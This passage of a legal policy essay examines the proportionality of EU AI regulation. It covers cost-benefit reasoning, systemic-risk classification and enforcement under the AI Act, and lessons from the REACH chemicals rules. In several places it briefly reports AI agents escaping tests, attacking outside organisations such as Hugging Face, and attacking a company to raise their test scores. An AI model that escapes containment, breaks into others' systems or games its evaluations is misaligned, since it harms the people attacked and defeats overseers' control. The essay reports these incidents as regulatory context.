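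Weitzman's argument probably applies to AI at least as well as to the climate, because nobody has experience with AI systems more capable than people. It is a good reason for an authority to plan for more than the most likely disaster, but a poor way to calculate a budget, since no government can spend an unlimited amount on one risk when it faces several.

Another response is to ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin. Applied to AI, it would favour a ban whenever someone could describe a route to extinction, however unlikely. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, concluded in *Maximin* (2020) that this is usually a bad rule for regulators, because they would give up large benefits to avoid unlikely dangers. He thought it could make sense when the worst outcome would be catastrophic, nobody could assign probabilities to it, and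 avoiding it would not require giving up too much. A €10 billion licence might meet the last condition, since its cost is less than 0.1% of the EU's yearly output, but a measure that gives up most of AI's potential benefits would be much less likely to meet it.

EU law leaves little room for using maximin alone, because a regulator who considered only the worst imaginable outcome would be aiming for zero risk and relying on conjecture. Sunstein's version is easier to reconcile with proportionality because it still takes costs into account.

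### How much spending the risk might justify

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones estimated how much society should spend on reducing AI's existential risk. He began with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output to deal with a risk of death of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. The comparison shows that a society has given up this much before, but not that it was right to do so.

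Jones's main argument uses the value people put on small reductions in their own risk of death. American regulators use figures of around $10 million for each death prevented. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year of output per head in the United States. If the danger is spread over 20 years, this would justify spending about 5% of output a year, provided the money removed the risk. Jones also built a fuller model that allows for uncertainty about the risk and about how well the spending works. In most of the cases he considered, the model justified spending at least 1% of output a year, even with no value placed on future generations.

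The EU's output is roughly €18 trillion a year, so 1% would be €180 billion, or 18 times the licence's hypothetical cost of €10 billion. This suggests that cost alone is not a good argument against moderate measures. But Jones was estimating how much to spend on reducing the risk, not whether any particular law would reduce it. A badly designed licence would waste €10 billion even if a budget of €180 billion were justified. His results also start from experts' opinions about the size of the risk, which a court would treat as supporting evidence at most.

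### Are the numbers invented?

Under the break-even method, the authority has to explain why it thinks the probability of an AI catastrophe is above 1.25%, and a company can argue that it is below. The authority does not have to state the probability itself, which nobody knows. This partly answers the fair criticism that including such a probability in a calculation only makes a guess look scientific. The remaining inputs are still guesses. If the licence removed a tenth of the risk rather than a fifth, the break-even probability would double to 2.5%.

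The weight formula is open to the same criticism, since somebody must decide that the evidence is plausible and deserves 1/2. Its grades are easier for judges to use because they resemble ordinary legal language, but they can also hide how much depends on one choice. An authority can use either method honestly by testing several values and publishing the ones that would change its decision. For the licence, this would show the public that the decision depends mostly on the quality of the evidence and on how many developers the licence would actually cover.

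A different complaint is that the possibility of extinction outweighs any cost, so the calculation always favors the strictest measure. The legal threshold partly answers this, because it excludes conjecture like that in the collider complaint before the balancing step. For harms that meet the threshold, an authority should apply the same reasoning to both sides. A pause could let a careless rival take the lead, or delay an invention that would have prevented some other catastrophe, and a tiny probability of either would also be multiplied by an enormous loss. When there are speculative disasters on both sides, the size of the loss gives no useful guidance, and the authority has to rely on harms with better evidence. Jones's result helps here because it does not depend on the value of trillions of future lives.

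### What delay would destroy

Delaying a new model can also cause irreversible harm, because patients may die who would have lived if the model had helped scientists find a treatment sooner. Suppose that a licence delayed such a model by a year and that 50,000 people died as a result. At €4 million per death, this adds €200 billion to the cost of the licence in that year, and the break-even probability rises from 1.25% to about 26%. An impact assessment that counted only the developers' lost income would miss nearly all of that cost.

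Jones studied the same conflict in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest case, people would accept roughly a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for living standards that grew by 10% a year. The acceptable risk falls steeply if extra income matters less to people as they become richer. It rises again if AI also helps people live longer, because AI could then save lives as well as end them.

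Gan's scenario gives some idea of what customers would lose during a period of safety research. If the research is barely productive enough for a pause-first policy to keep both promises, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI services over five years, including all of the value from the first two years. If research is as productive as the scenario assumes, a pause of 7.5 months is enough, and customers lose about 4%. These figures exclude losses to patients and other people who never bought the service.

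An authority should take lost treatments as seriously as feared disasters, but it should ask for the same quality of evidence for both, because a company's claim that its next model will cure a disease is also a forecast. Some of the benefit may be available from existing models, and a treatment that arrives late still helps everyone who falls ill afterwards, whereas extinction is irreversible. The legislature can also reduce the loss from delay, for example by setting short deadlines for licensing decisions and giving priority to models built for medical research.

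## The EU AI Act as a test of proportionality

In the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, EU legislators set stricter rules for uses of AI that pose greater risks. They presented this in Recital 26 as the way to keep the rules proportionate. The Act contains versions of the first three of the six measures, up to restricting or withdrawing a model.

### Four groups of uses, and separate rules for models

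Most of the Act concerns AI systems, meaning finished products, and sorts them by what people use them for.

| Group | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring; making intimate images of real people without their consent | Ban |
| High risk | Screening job applicants; a safety component of a medical device | Risk management, suitable data, human oversight and checks before sale |
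| Limited risk | Chatbots; AI-generated pictures | People must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI or its output |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters | No new duties |

General-purpose models don't fit these groups, because companies can build the same model into a spam filter or a recruitment tool. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) describes how legislators added separate rules for them late in the negotiations, after ChatGPT came out. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page, every provider of such a model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties.

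In July 2026 the European Union postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems through the Digital Omnibus law. The duties for listed uses, such as recruitment, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise those companies. Legislators concluded that keeping the original dates did not justify the extra cost of complying on time.

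That is a reasonable proportionality argument, since a company that has to guess what a rule requires may spend more without making its product safer. But the legislators considered only the cost of complying on time, not the harm the delay might allow. They also said their changes would not reduce protection, which is hard to accept for the 16 months in which employers may use recruitment tools that nobody has checked against the new requirements.

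The legislators did not delay the rules on general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. Providers whose models were already on the market at that time have until August 2027 to comply.

### Classifying a model as a systemic risk

A model poses systemic risk under the Act if it has "high-impact capabilities", which means that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The classification works like this:

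1. The provider adds up the training compute. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if the total is above 10^25 FLOP. Carey notes that the total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.
2. The provider notifies the Commission. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, it has two weeks from the moment the model passes the threshold, or from the moment it knows that the model will. If it says nothing and the Commission finds out, the Commission may designate the model itself.
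3. The provider may contest the presumption. It has to send its arguments with the notification and show that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that these arguments must concern the model's capabilities. If they don't convince the Commission, the classification stands.
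4. The Commission may also designate a model that is below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel of independent experts. It uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the number of parameters, the training data, how autonomously the model works, and how many businesses and people in the EU use it.
5. A provider whose model the Commission has designated in this way may ask for a reassessment after six months, if it has new and objective reasons. The Commission publishes a list of all models with systemic risk.

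Under this procedure, the developer must prove that its model is safe enough to avoid the extra duties. The Commission's guidance on precaution allows authorities to shift the burden of proof in this way, and the developer knows the model best.

Article 52 gives the right to a reassessment only to providers whose models the Commission designated under Annex XIII. A provider whose model passes the compute threshold has to make any argument against classification when it notifies the Commission, which may be before training has finished and anyone has tested the model. Article 52 does not expressly entitle it to ask again once test results are available. This fits badly with the Commission's criterion of review.

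Once a model has the classification, Article 55 requires its provider to evaluate it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. The provider must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks. According to *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), from the Arabic-language news site Arab48, publishing a model under an open licence can spare a developer some of the documentation, but not if the model poses systemic risk.

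Most of the leading developers meet these duties by following the Code of Practice. In the Omnibus, however, legislators stated that codes of practice have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption that a company has complied.

### Which duties apply during training

Only the duty to notify clearly applies to a model that is still in training.

| Duty | During training | On the market |
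|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission about compute | Yes | Yes, if the provider has not done so |
| Documentation, copyright policy, training summary | Not yet due | Yes |
| Evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks | Disputed | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | Disputed | Yes |
| Protect the model against cyberattacks | Disputed | Yes |
| Obey a restriction, withdrawal or recall | No | Yes |

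The dispute arises because the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, while Article 55 covers risks from a model's development. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some legal experts think the Act applies only to models already on the market. The Act's definition of a provider supports their reading, since it covers a company that develops a model and places it on the market. But Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48.

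Punto Informatico quotes a Commission official who offered a compromise. The Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but the Act applies if a model escapes from the test and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

This reading would let the Commission respond to an accident, but if the duties begin only when a model escapes, the Commission can't enforce the safeguards that would have kept it contained. A developer also wouldn't know whether the duties applied until something went wrong. The Charter requires the law itself to set out any limit on a company's freedom, so a fine based on this reading would be open to challenge. Legislators could remove the doubt by stating that Article 55 applies from the start of a large training run, which would burden developers much less than requiring a licence.

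### What the Commission can order

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can ask for documents under Article 91 and evaluate a model itself under Article 92. Under Article 93 it can then ask a provider to comply with its duties, to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Under Article 93, the European Commission may request new safeguards only if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU, but a withdrawal only has to be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the article oddly requires more evidence for an extra safeguard than for removing the whole product. A court would be unlikely to accept that reading, because a withdrawal is unnecessary if a safeguard would protect people equally well. The Commission would be wise to carry out the evaluation before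 either step.

Before it requests a measure, the Commission may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. This procedure suits the necessity test, since the company has a strong incentive to propose the mildest measure that will work. It could also solve the main problem with the voluntary pauses of 2026, when each company decided for itself that it was safe to restart. A company could offer to keep a dangerous function switched off until outside testers had confirmed the repair, and once the Commission made that offer binding, the company could not withdraw it.

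Providers also have the procedural safeguards of the EU's general law on product inspections, including a chance to be heard, according to a recital reproduced by Springlex, an unofficial online copy of the Act.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million, and a company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. The Commission can also fine a company that ignores a measure requested under Article 93, so these requests are binding in practice.

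cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports Virkkunen's view that companies' warnings about extinction may be partly marketing, but that a company should not sell a system it calls very dangerous. A developer's warning is a good reason to investigate, but if the Commission treated it as grounds for withdrawing a model, companies would soon stop giving warnings.

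### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set asked about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on sale. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among those contacted.

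It is not entirely clear how binding the requests were. Mondaq calls them legally binding, but Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, says the AI Office titled them "Simple request for information". A company may ignore a simple request about an AI system but risks a fine for a misleading answer. Mondaq says Article 91 lets the Commission require the documents for general-purpose models, so a provider that didn't reply would be taking a risk.

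In October the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacking incidents because it considered the documents they had disclosed voluntarily insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European companies, and how OpenAI and Anthropic had changed their risk assessments. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* says both companies replied on 24 November.

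In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined anyone by then. Some of the sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, so a case would probably test how far the Act applies before release.

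The Commission has used its powers in the order that proportionality suggests, asking questions before imposing anything. But it did not get its answers until four months after the attack on Hugging Face. That may be fast enough for an attack that people could stop and investigate, but much too slow for a model that had spread beyond anyone's control.

Proceedings against only OpenAI and Anthropic would also raise the question of equal treatment. According to Punto Informatico, Virkkunen has mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations as well. US President Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. The Commission would need to explain what made the two companies' conduct different, for example that their agents had broken into outside organisations.

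### Compute as a measure of risk

The compute threshold is the most criticised part of the scheme. The legal scholar Martin Ebers argues that a model's risk also depends on its design, the quality of its training and how people use it, and that smaller models can be as risky as larger ones or even outperform them. He also says the figure was influenced by lobbying from France and Germany, which wanted to keep their start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, below the threshold. Carey points out that developers can make a model more capable by letting it use more computing power when it answers, which does not add to the training compute that the threshold measures.

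The best defence of the compute threshold is that a developer can plan and count the operations before a model exists, whereas nobody can test the abilities of a model that hasn't been trained. The threshold also resembles the cheap first test that Mougan and colleagues recommend for evaluations, because the Commission can correct mistakes by removing the classification from a harmless model above the threshold or applying it to a dangerous one below.

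How accurate the threshold has to be depends on what happens to the models it catches. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 models exceed it and only ten are dangerous. If each evaluation costs €2 million, developers spend €180 million on testing the other 90, and a legislature could reasonably accept that cost to find the ten. A training ban at the same threshold would prevent 90 harmless models. The criticisms by Ebers and Carey are therefore limited objections to the Act's present duties, but they would be serious objections to a ban based on 10^25 FLOP.

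More models also pass the threshold each year. Carey reports about 25 above it in 2025, all from private companies, and 63 that had reached a tenth of it, 10^24 FLOP, by the end of 2024. If training runs grew tenfold, the successors of all 63 would pass the threshold. Many of them would be far from the most advanced models by then, so the presumption would cover models that don't meet the Act's own definition of high-impact capabilities.

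The Commission can change the figure through a delegated act, a procedure that lets it amend non-essential parts of a law without a new vote on the whole law. Article 51(3) requires it to do this when necessary for the threshold to reflect the state of the art. The threshold is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. Carey expects that frequent changes will be needed and that each will come after the technology has moved on.

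Raising the compute threshold would create a different problem, because a model doesn't become safer when a better one appears. A model that could help somebody make a pathogen in 2026 could still do so in 2028, even if it was no longer among the most advanced. The better solution is to keep compute as a first filter and add tests of dangerous abilities. Article 51(3) allows the Commission to add benchmarks, and Ebers recommends that it do so.

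### Whether the Act is really based on risk

Ebers supports regulation based on risk, but argues that important parts of the Act don't follow that approach.

Ebers first objects that the Act does not require a comparison of a system's risks with its benefits. EU law on medical devices allows a manufacturer to accept some risks if the benefits outweigh them. A diagnostic program that nobody can fully explain may be more accurate than one that doctors can follow step by step, and Ebers finds it unclear whether the AI Act lets a manufacturer choose the more accurate one. The Act's defenders can answer that it leaves room for such choices because it requires only "sufficient" transparency and "appropriate" accuracy, and Ebers himself suggests reading it this way. Still, the legislature could have allowed such trade-offs explicitly, as it did for medical devices.

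Ebers also criticises the evidence behind the categories. The Commission relied heavily on public consultations when it drafted the Act, and admitted that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. Neither the Commission nor the legislature explained how it chose the list of high-risk uses. In the Alpharma case, by contrast, the institutions could at least point to scientific reports. This is probably Ebers's strongest point, because a legislature that acts on incomplete evidence can still say what evidence it had.

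A third difficulty is that the Act classifies products by fixed lists of uses rather than by how dangerous each one is. A tool that finds duplicate entries in a database can be classed as high-risk just because of the sector it serves, and its provider then has to document why it qualifies for an exception. However, lists let companies find out cheaply which rules apply to them, and authorities don't have to assess thousands of products individually. The EU's Omnibus reduced some of the unnecessary burden. Software that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component, and registration is simpler for providers that use the exception.

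Ebers objects to the rules on general-purpose models, arguing that a regulator should control risky applications and stay neutral about the underlying technology. That was reasonable when the main danger came from what customers did with a model. But the attack on Hugging Face happened during a developer's own test, before there was any application to regulate, so rules limited to applications would not have covered it.

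None of these objections would likely persuade a court that the Act was manifestly inappropriate. They matter more to the Commission, which can correct several of the problems through guidelines and delegated acts.

### Whether systemic risk is too vague

Carey, a legal researcher at Stockholm University, thinks the idea of systemic risk is itself the problem. In finance, the term describes a failure that spreads from one institution to others that depend on it, and regulators have seen this happen. In the AI Act, it covers a much wider range of harms, many of them speculative. The Act treats a model as either posing systemic risk or not, instead of grading the risk as it does for AI systems.

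The European Commission gives its reasons for the category in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). It argues that the most advanced models may create new kinds of risk because they extend what is possible. Its examples include easier development of chemical or biological weapons, difficulty controlling autonomous models, and large-scale discrimination or disinformation.

A broad definition is useful because a closed list written in 2023 might well have left out hundreds of agents attacking a company to improve their test scores. However, the precautionary principle doesn't excuse a rule that leaves companies uncertain about what they must do. Some vagueness is tolerable in a duty to test and report, because a company that misjudges the scope loses only time and money. But the Commission would have to name the specific harm it feared before it withdrew a model.

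Carey also warns that the vagueness leaves the decision to the companies, which will prefer risks they can measure. A draft of the Code of Practice made it optional for developers to consider risks to fundamental rights, while other risks were compulsory. The defence of this approach is that developers have most of the expertise and the Commission can overrule them. The Commission gained that power in August 2026, which strengthens the defence, but it will remain theoretical until the Commission rejects a company's assessment.

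The last gap Carey identifies lies between models and the products built on them. A company that builds an AI system on another company's model has only transparency duties, unless the system counts as high-risk. Yet the European Commission accepts that a weaker model can become a systemic risk through "scaffolding", the tools and instructions that others add to it. The Commission could then designate the model under Annex XIII, but the duties would fall on the company that trained it, even if another company's additions made it dangerous.

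## What the REACH chemicals rules suggest for escalating duties on AI

The AI Act sets basic duties for every general-purpose model and much heavier ones for models with systemic risk, with nothing in between. EU chemicals law has more steps, and regulators have almost 20 years of experience with them. The law is *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), known as REACH, for registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals. Under its first article, the precautionary principle underpins its provisions.

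### How the duties grow

A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency. The larger the quantity, the more the company has to find out about the substance.

| Tonnes a year, per company | What the company must submit |
|---|---|
| 1 | Basic data on the substance's properties and toxicity, its uses, and advice on using it safely |
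| 10 | More toxicity data, and a chemical safety report explaining how users can control the risk |
| 100 | The same, plus proposals for longer and more expensive tests |
| 1,000 | The same, plus proposals for the most demanding tests |

From 100 tonnes, a company proposes the expensive tests and waits for ECHA's decision before running them, which prevents needless animal tests. It may also draw conclusions from chemically similar substances, if it can justify them. Companies that register the same substance submit most of their hazard data together, unless this would be disproportionately costly or reveal commercially sensitive information.

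After registration, ECHA checks a share of the dossiers, and member states investigate substances that worry them. ECHA lists a substance as of very high concern if, for example, it causes cancer, or persists in the environment and builds up in living things. The European Commission can then make the substance subject to authorisation and set a date after which nobody may use it without permission. Separately, the Commission and the member states can restrict some or all uses of any substance that poses an unacceptable risk.

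Few substances reach the later stages of REACH. National Law Review's *Defra Launches Technical Consultation on ATRm* (2026) reports that before Brexit about 20,000 substances on the British market had an EU registration. ECHA's list of substances of very high concern has about 250 entries.

### Who has to prove what

Article 5 of REACH is titled "No data, no market". Companies may not make or sell a substance that requires registration until they have registered it. Under the earlier rules, authorities had to investigate older substances themselves, and they completed very few investigations.

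REACH puts less of the burden of proof on companies than its slogan suggests. Garnett and Parsons contrast the Commission's communication, which leaves open who must produce the evidence, with the Wingspread Statement, in which a conference of scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists wanted whoever proposes an activity to prove it safe. Registration under REACH is milder than that. The company must supply data and explain how to control the risk, but it doesn't need ECHA's agreement that the substance is safe. It has to prove its case only at the authorisation stage. To restrict a substance, the authorities must show that the risk is unacceptable.

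The European Court of Justice considered whether registration was proportionate in S.P.C.M. (2009). REACH exempted polymers, the long molecules that make up most plastics, from registration. But a company still had to register a monomer, one of the smaller molecules that polymers are built from, if the monomer made up at least 2% of the polymer's weight and came to a tonne or more a year. Several companies objected that a monomer no longer exists separately once it is part of a polymer, and that importers could hardly find out which monomers their foreign suppliers had used.

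The judges upheld the duty, accepting that information about the monomers would help protect health and the environment, and that exempting importers would have given them an advantage over European manufacturers. They did not find the burden excessive, partly because the number of monomers is limited and companies can share data and costs. AI developers would find sharing harder because each advanced model is different, whereas a chemical is the same substance whoever makes it. Developers could share test methods but would still have to pay to test their own models.

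Article 60 of *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* gives a company two routes to an authorisation:

1. The company shows that it adequately controls the risk. The Commission must then grant the authorisation, and the company need not prove that the substance is useful.
2. The company shows that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and that there is no suitable alternative.

Applicants cannot use the first route for substances that have no known safe level of exposure, such as some carcinogens, or for those that persist in the environment and accumulate in living things. Every authorisation normally carries conditions such as monitoring and comes up for review after a set period. The holder must also keep exposure as low as is technically and practically possible.

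Judges have enforced the second route strictly. In Sweden v Commission (2019), Sweden challenged an authorisation for two lead-based pigments used in products such as road markings, because it believed safer pigments were available. The General Court annulled the authorisation because the Commission still had doubts about the alternatives and had tried to deal with them by attaching conditions. The judges held that the company had to prove that no suitable alternative existed, and that the Commission had to refuse if doubts remained after a proper examination. The Court of Justice largely upheld the judgment in 2021.

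A licence for training AI models could use both routes. A developer that showed its safeguards contained the danger would get a licence without having to show that the model was useful. For a risk with no known safe level, which for now probably includes permanent loss of control, the developer would have to show that the model's benefits outweighed the risk and that no safer model could provide them. If it wanted to train a large new model to design medicines, for example, the authority would ask whether a smaller specialised model would do.

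This second test fits general-purpose models badly. A pigment has a few known uses, and experts can compare it with other pigments for each one. A developer often can't predict what a general-purpose model will be useful for, so it would struggle to prove that no suitable alternative exists. If judges were as strict as in the pigments case, hardly any developer could get a licence this way.

### Relief for research

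REACH exempts product and process research from registration for five years. The company notifies ECHA of its identity, the substance, the estimated quantity and the customers taking part, and can start two weeks later unless ECHA says otherwise. ECHA may require that only those customers' staff handle the substance under reasonably controlled conditions, that nobody supplies it to the public, and that the company collects what is left for disposal. The company can ask for up to five more years, or ten if the substance is only for developing medicines or will not go on the market, but must show that its research programme justifies the extension.

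This would be a useful model for the period before an AI model's release, which the AI Act largely exempts. A developer would notify the authority of a risky experiment and could normally begin after two weeks, while the authority could require an isolated test environment or limit who had access. This would burden research much less than requiring a licence. It would also have given an authority the chance to ask about containment before the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, although two weeks is a short time to find a configuration error.

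The exemption works for chemicals because researchers usually need small quantities. In AI, the largest experiments may be the most dangerous, so a legislature would have to limit the size of exempt experiments. Collecting leftover chemicals also has only a weak equivalent in AI, since a developer can delete its own copy of a model but not copies others have made.

### What the rules have achieved

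REACH has produced a great deal of information, but much of it is poor. When a company registers a substance, ECHA checks only that the dossier is complete. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment reported in 2018 that about a third of the dossiers it had examined for substances made in the largest quantities lacked required data. REACH originally required ECHA to check at least 5% of dossiers properly, and the Commission raised this to 20% in 2020.

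AI rules could have the same weakness. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) points out that more paperwork from a process the provider controls does not necessarily provide independent verification. How well a legal duty to report incidents works depends largely on how many incidents the reports cover, how quickly the reports arrive, and whether the regulator has the staff and penalties to follow them up.

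The record is worst for PFAS, a group of roughly 10,000 very durable chemicals that repel water and grease. Manufacturers use them in products such as non-stick pans and rain jackets, and scientists have linked some of them to cancer and reduced fertility. The European Court of Auditors concluded in *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026) that "no data, no market" had largely remained theoretical for these substances. According to Boursorama's *PFAS : le bouclier réglementaire de l'UE présente "de nombreuses failles"* (2026), this is because companies make or import most PFAS in quantities below one tonne a year, or as polymers, and so don't have to register them.

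Restricting a PFAS takes five years on average, and assessing its hazards takes about six, according to G4Food's *UE nu a reușit să limiteze substanțele chimice toxice „eterne*. Once a PFAS is restricted, manufacturers often switch to a similar one that the restriction doesn't cover, which regulators call regrettable substitution. A third of member states carried out no targeted checks on PFAS between 2020 and 2025, and some blamed limited laboratory capacity.

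Delaying restrictions also has costs. The Brussels Times' *EU failing to protect consumers from ‘forever chemicals’* puts the healthcare costs associated with PFAS in Europe at €52 billion to €84 billion a year. The auditors did not examine what restrictions would cost the economy, so their report can't show whether faster action would have been proportionate.

The Commission has known about some of these gaps for years but won't close them soon. According to El Español's *Europa aparca su gran reforma de los químicos* (2026), the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board gave a negative opinion on its plan for a general revision of REACH in September 2025, and in April 2026 the Commission announced that it would not propose one for now. National Law Review's *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* (2026) concludes that registration of polymers appears to be no longer under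 consideration, though the Commission can still make technical changes to the annexes.

Britain, which kept its own version of REACH after Brexit, plans to reduce the hazard data that companies routinely submit for substances already registered in the EU, and to let its regulator demand more where needed. A similar approach could suit AI models that closely resemble ones already tested, if the regulator had enough experts to notice which models needed a closer look.

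### A ban with exceptions

In 2023 Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden proposed an almost complete ban on PFAS as a group, which would stop companies from replacing one banned PFAS with another. Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction* (2026) counts almost five and a half years from the plan's formal announcement in July 2021 to the end of ECHA's evaluation on 19 November 2026.

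Two of ECHA's committees agreed that existing rules on PFAS were inadequate, but they disagreed about exceptions to a ban. The risk committee considered a complete ban the most effective way to reduce emissions and warned that exceptions would lead to additional emissions and uncontrolled risk, as tv3.lt's *„Amžinųjų chemikalų“ yra ir keptuvėse* reports. The socio-economic committee supported exceptions for uses where a ban's costs to society would be larger than its benefits. Exceptions would let more PFAS into the environment, so they are not an equally effective milder measure, and the case for them rests on balancing those costs and benefits.

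The socio-economic committee could not finish that balancing. Greenberg Traurig's *EU-Wide PFAS Restrictions Move Forward Under REACH* (2026) explains that it did not assess eight sectors in detail, including printing, machinery and military uses, and recommended exempting them temporarily until someone could decide whether a ban would be proportionate there. According to ABC Color's *La agencia química de la UE respalda restringir PFAS a escala europea* (2026), the committee also supported extra measures to limit emissions from exempt uses, although it lacked the information to assess their costs and benefits. The Commission must now draft the restriction, and the member states will vote on it. The Commission would be wise to fill this gap first, because judges in the fipronil case annulled restrictions for which it had not compared the effects of acting and not acting.

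A legislature considering a ban on large training runs would face the same choice about uses that nobody had assessed. It could allow them until it had evidence that a ban was justified, as the committee recommended for the eight sectors, or forbid them until the developer had justified an exception. The first choice is easier to defend as proportionate. But PFAS accumulate slowly, whereas a single training run might cause an irreversible disaster, so a temporary exemption could defeat the purpose of the ban.

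The auditors also found that the EU has started no new restriction procedures for PFAS since the five countries proposed their broad ban, although officials may have had good reasons to wait for it. Regulators working on a general pause for AI would need to keep acting against individual models in the meantime.

### Compute in place of tonnage

A threshold based on training compute resembles one based on tonnage, because companies can calculate both in advance. The REACH thresholds also rise tenfold at each step, which would suit AI. For example, a legislature could require basic documentation and quick tests from 10^24 FLOP, and a full safety report from 10^25, the AI Act's present threshold for systemic risk. From 10^26 it could require proposals for expensive tests, such as laboratory trials, and from 10^27 long studies, run by outside testers, of whether people could lose control of the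 model. A company just above 10^25 FLOP would then have much lighter duties than one that used a hundred times as much compute.

Tonnage, however, is a rough guide to exposure, because the more of a substance companies make, the more of it reaches people and the environment. It doesn't measure how poisonous the substance is. Compute is a loose guide to a model's abilities, and therefore to how much harm it could do. Because it doesn't measure how many people use the model, an AI regulator that wanted to measure exposure would have to count users or the number of copies running at once.

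Both thresholds also miss dangers that build up from amounts below them. If ten companies each import 900 kilograms of the same PFAS, nine tonnes enter the market and none of the companies has to register it. A regulator that counts compute model by model would similarly overlook the combined effect of many smaller models. A tonne of a given chemical stays equally toxic, but a compute threshold becomes less accurate over time because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less compute. REACH partly makes up for its crude threshold by listing substances for their hazards, and the AI Act similarly lets the Commission designate a model below the compute threshold.

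The most serious difference between chemicals and AI is in testing. A chemist can make a few grams of a substance and learn its toxicity before a factory makes a thousand tonnes, because its properties don't depend on the quantity. Developers can't do the same with an AI model, because a smaller model is a different product and the larger one may have abilities it lacks. A "no data, no market" rule is therefore workable for the release of a model, when there is a finished product to examine, but a "no data, no training" rule would require evidence that can't fully exist yet. The developer could offer tests of earlier models and of the new model at intervals during training, and the authority could allow the run to continue in steps.

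AI tests are also less reliable than chemical tests. Under REACH, companies must normally use toxicity tests that the Commission or ECHA has recognised, so a court can check whether a company followed the method. Researchers haven't agreed on equivalent tests for AI, and a threshold that required unreliable ones would burden companies for little benefit. Until better tests exist, a legislature could reasonably require developers to try several methods and publish the limits of each.

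A model can also change after its release, when the developer updates it or customers connect it to new tools. Some REACH rules deal with similar changes in how chemicals are made and used. A company whose output reaches the next threshold must immediately tell ECHA what further information it will need. A business that uses a substance in a way its supplier's safety report doesn't cover generally has to write its own report. Under a similar AI rule, a company that made a model more dangerous by adding tools would have to assess the result itself. This would close the gap Carey found between models and the products built on them.

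### Applying the stages to AI

| Stage in REACH | Possible counterpart for AI | Where the comparison is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Disclosure duty, with more tests as compute grows | A model can't be tested in small quantities before training |
| Evaluation | The AI Office checks documents and tests models itself | Results may be out of date within months |
| Listing as a substance of very high concern | Public list of models with proven dangerous abilities | Abilities can change after listing |
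| Authorisation | Licence before a large training run | Uses are too varied to compare with alternatives |
| Restriction | Withdrawal of a model, or a ban on training | Copies may already be out of reach |

Some papers on AI already propose duties similar to the early stages of REACH. *AI Model Registries* (2024) proposes that governments keep registers of AI models, and cites ECHA's guide to REACH as one precedent. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022) argues, without relying on REACH, that developers must prove that they comply with the law, because civil society often lacks the money, time, expertise or data to prove that they don't. It also calls for a moratorium on deploying and selling large models on a wide scale, which goes further than REACH registration, where a company may sell a chemical as soon as it has supplied the data.

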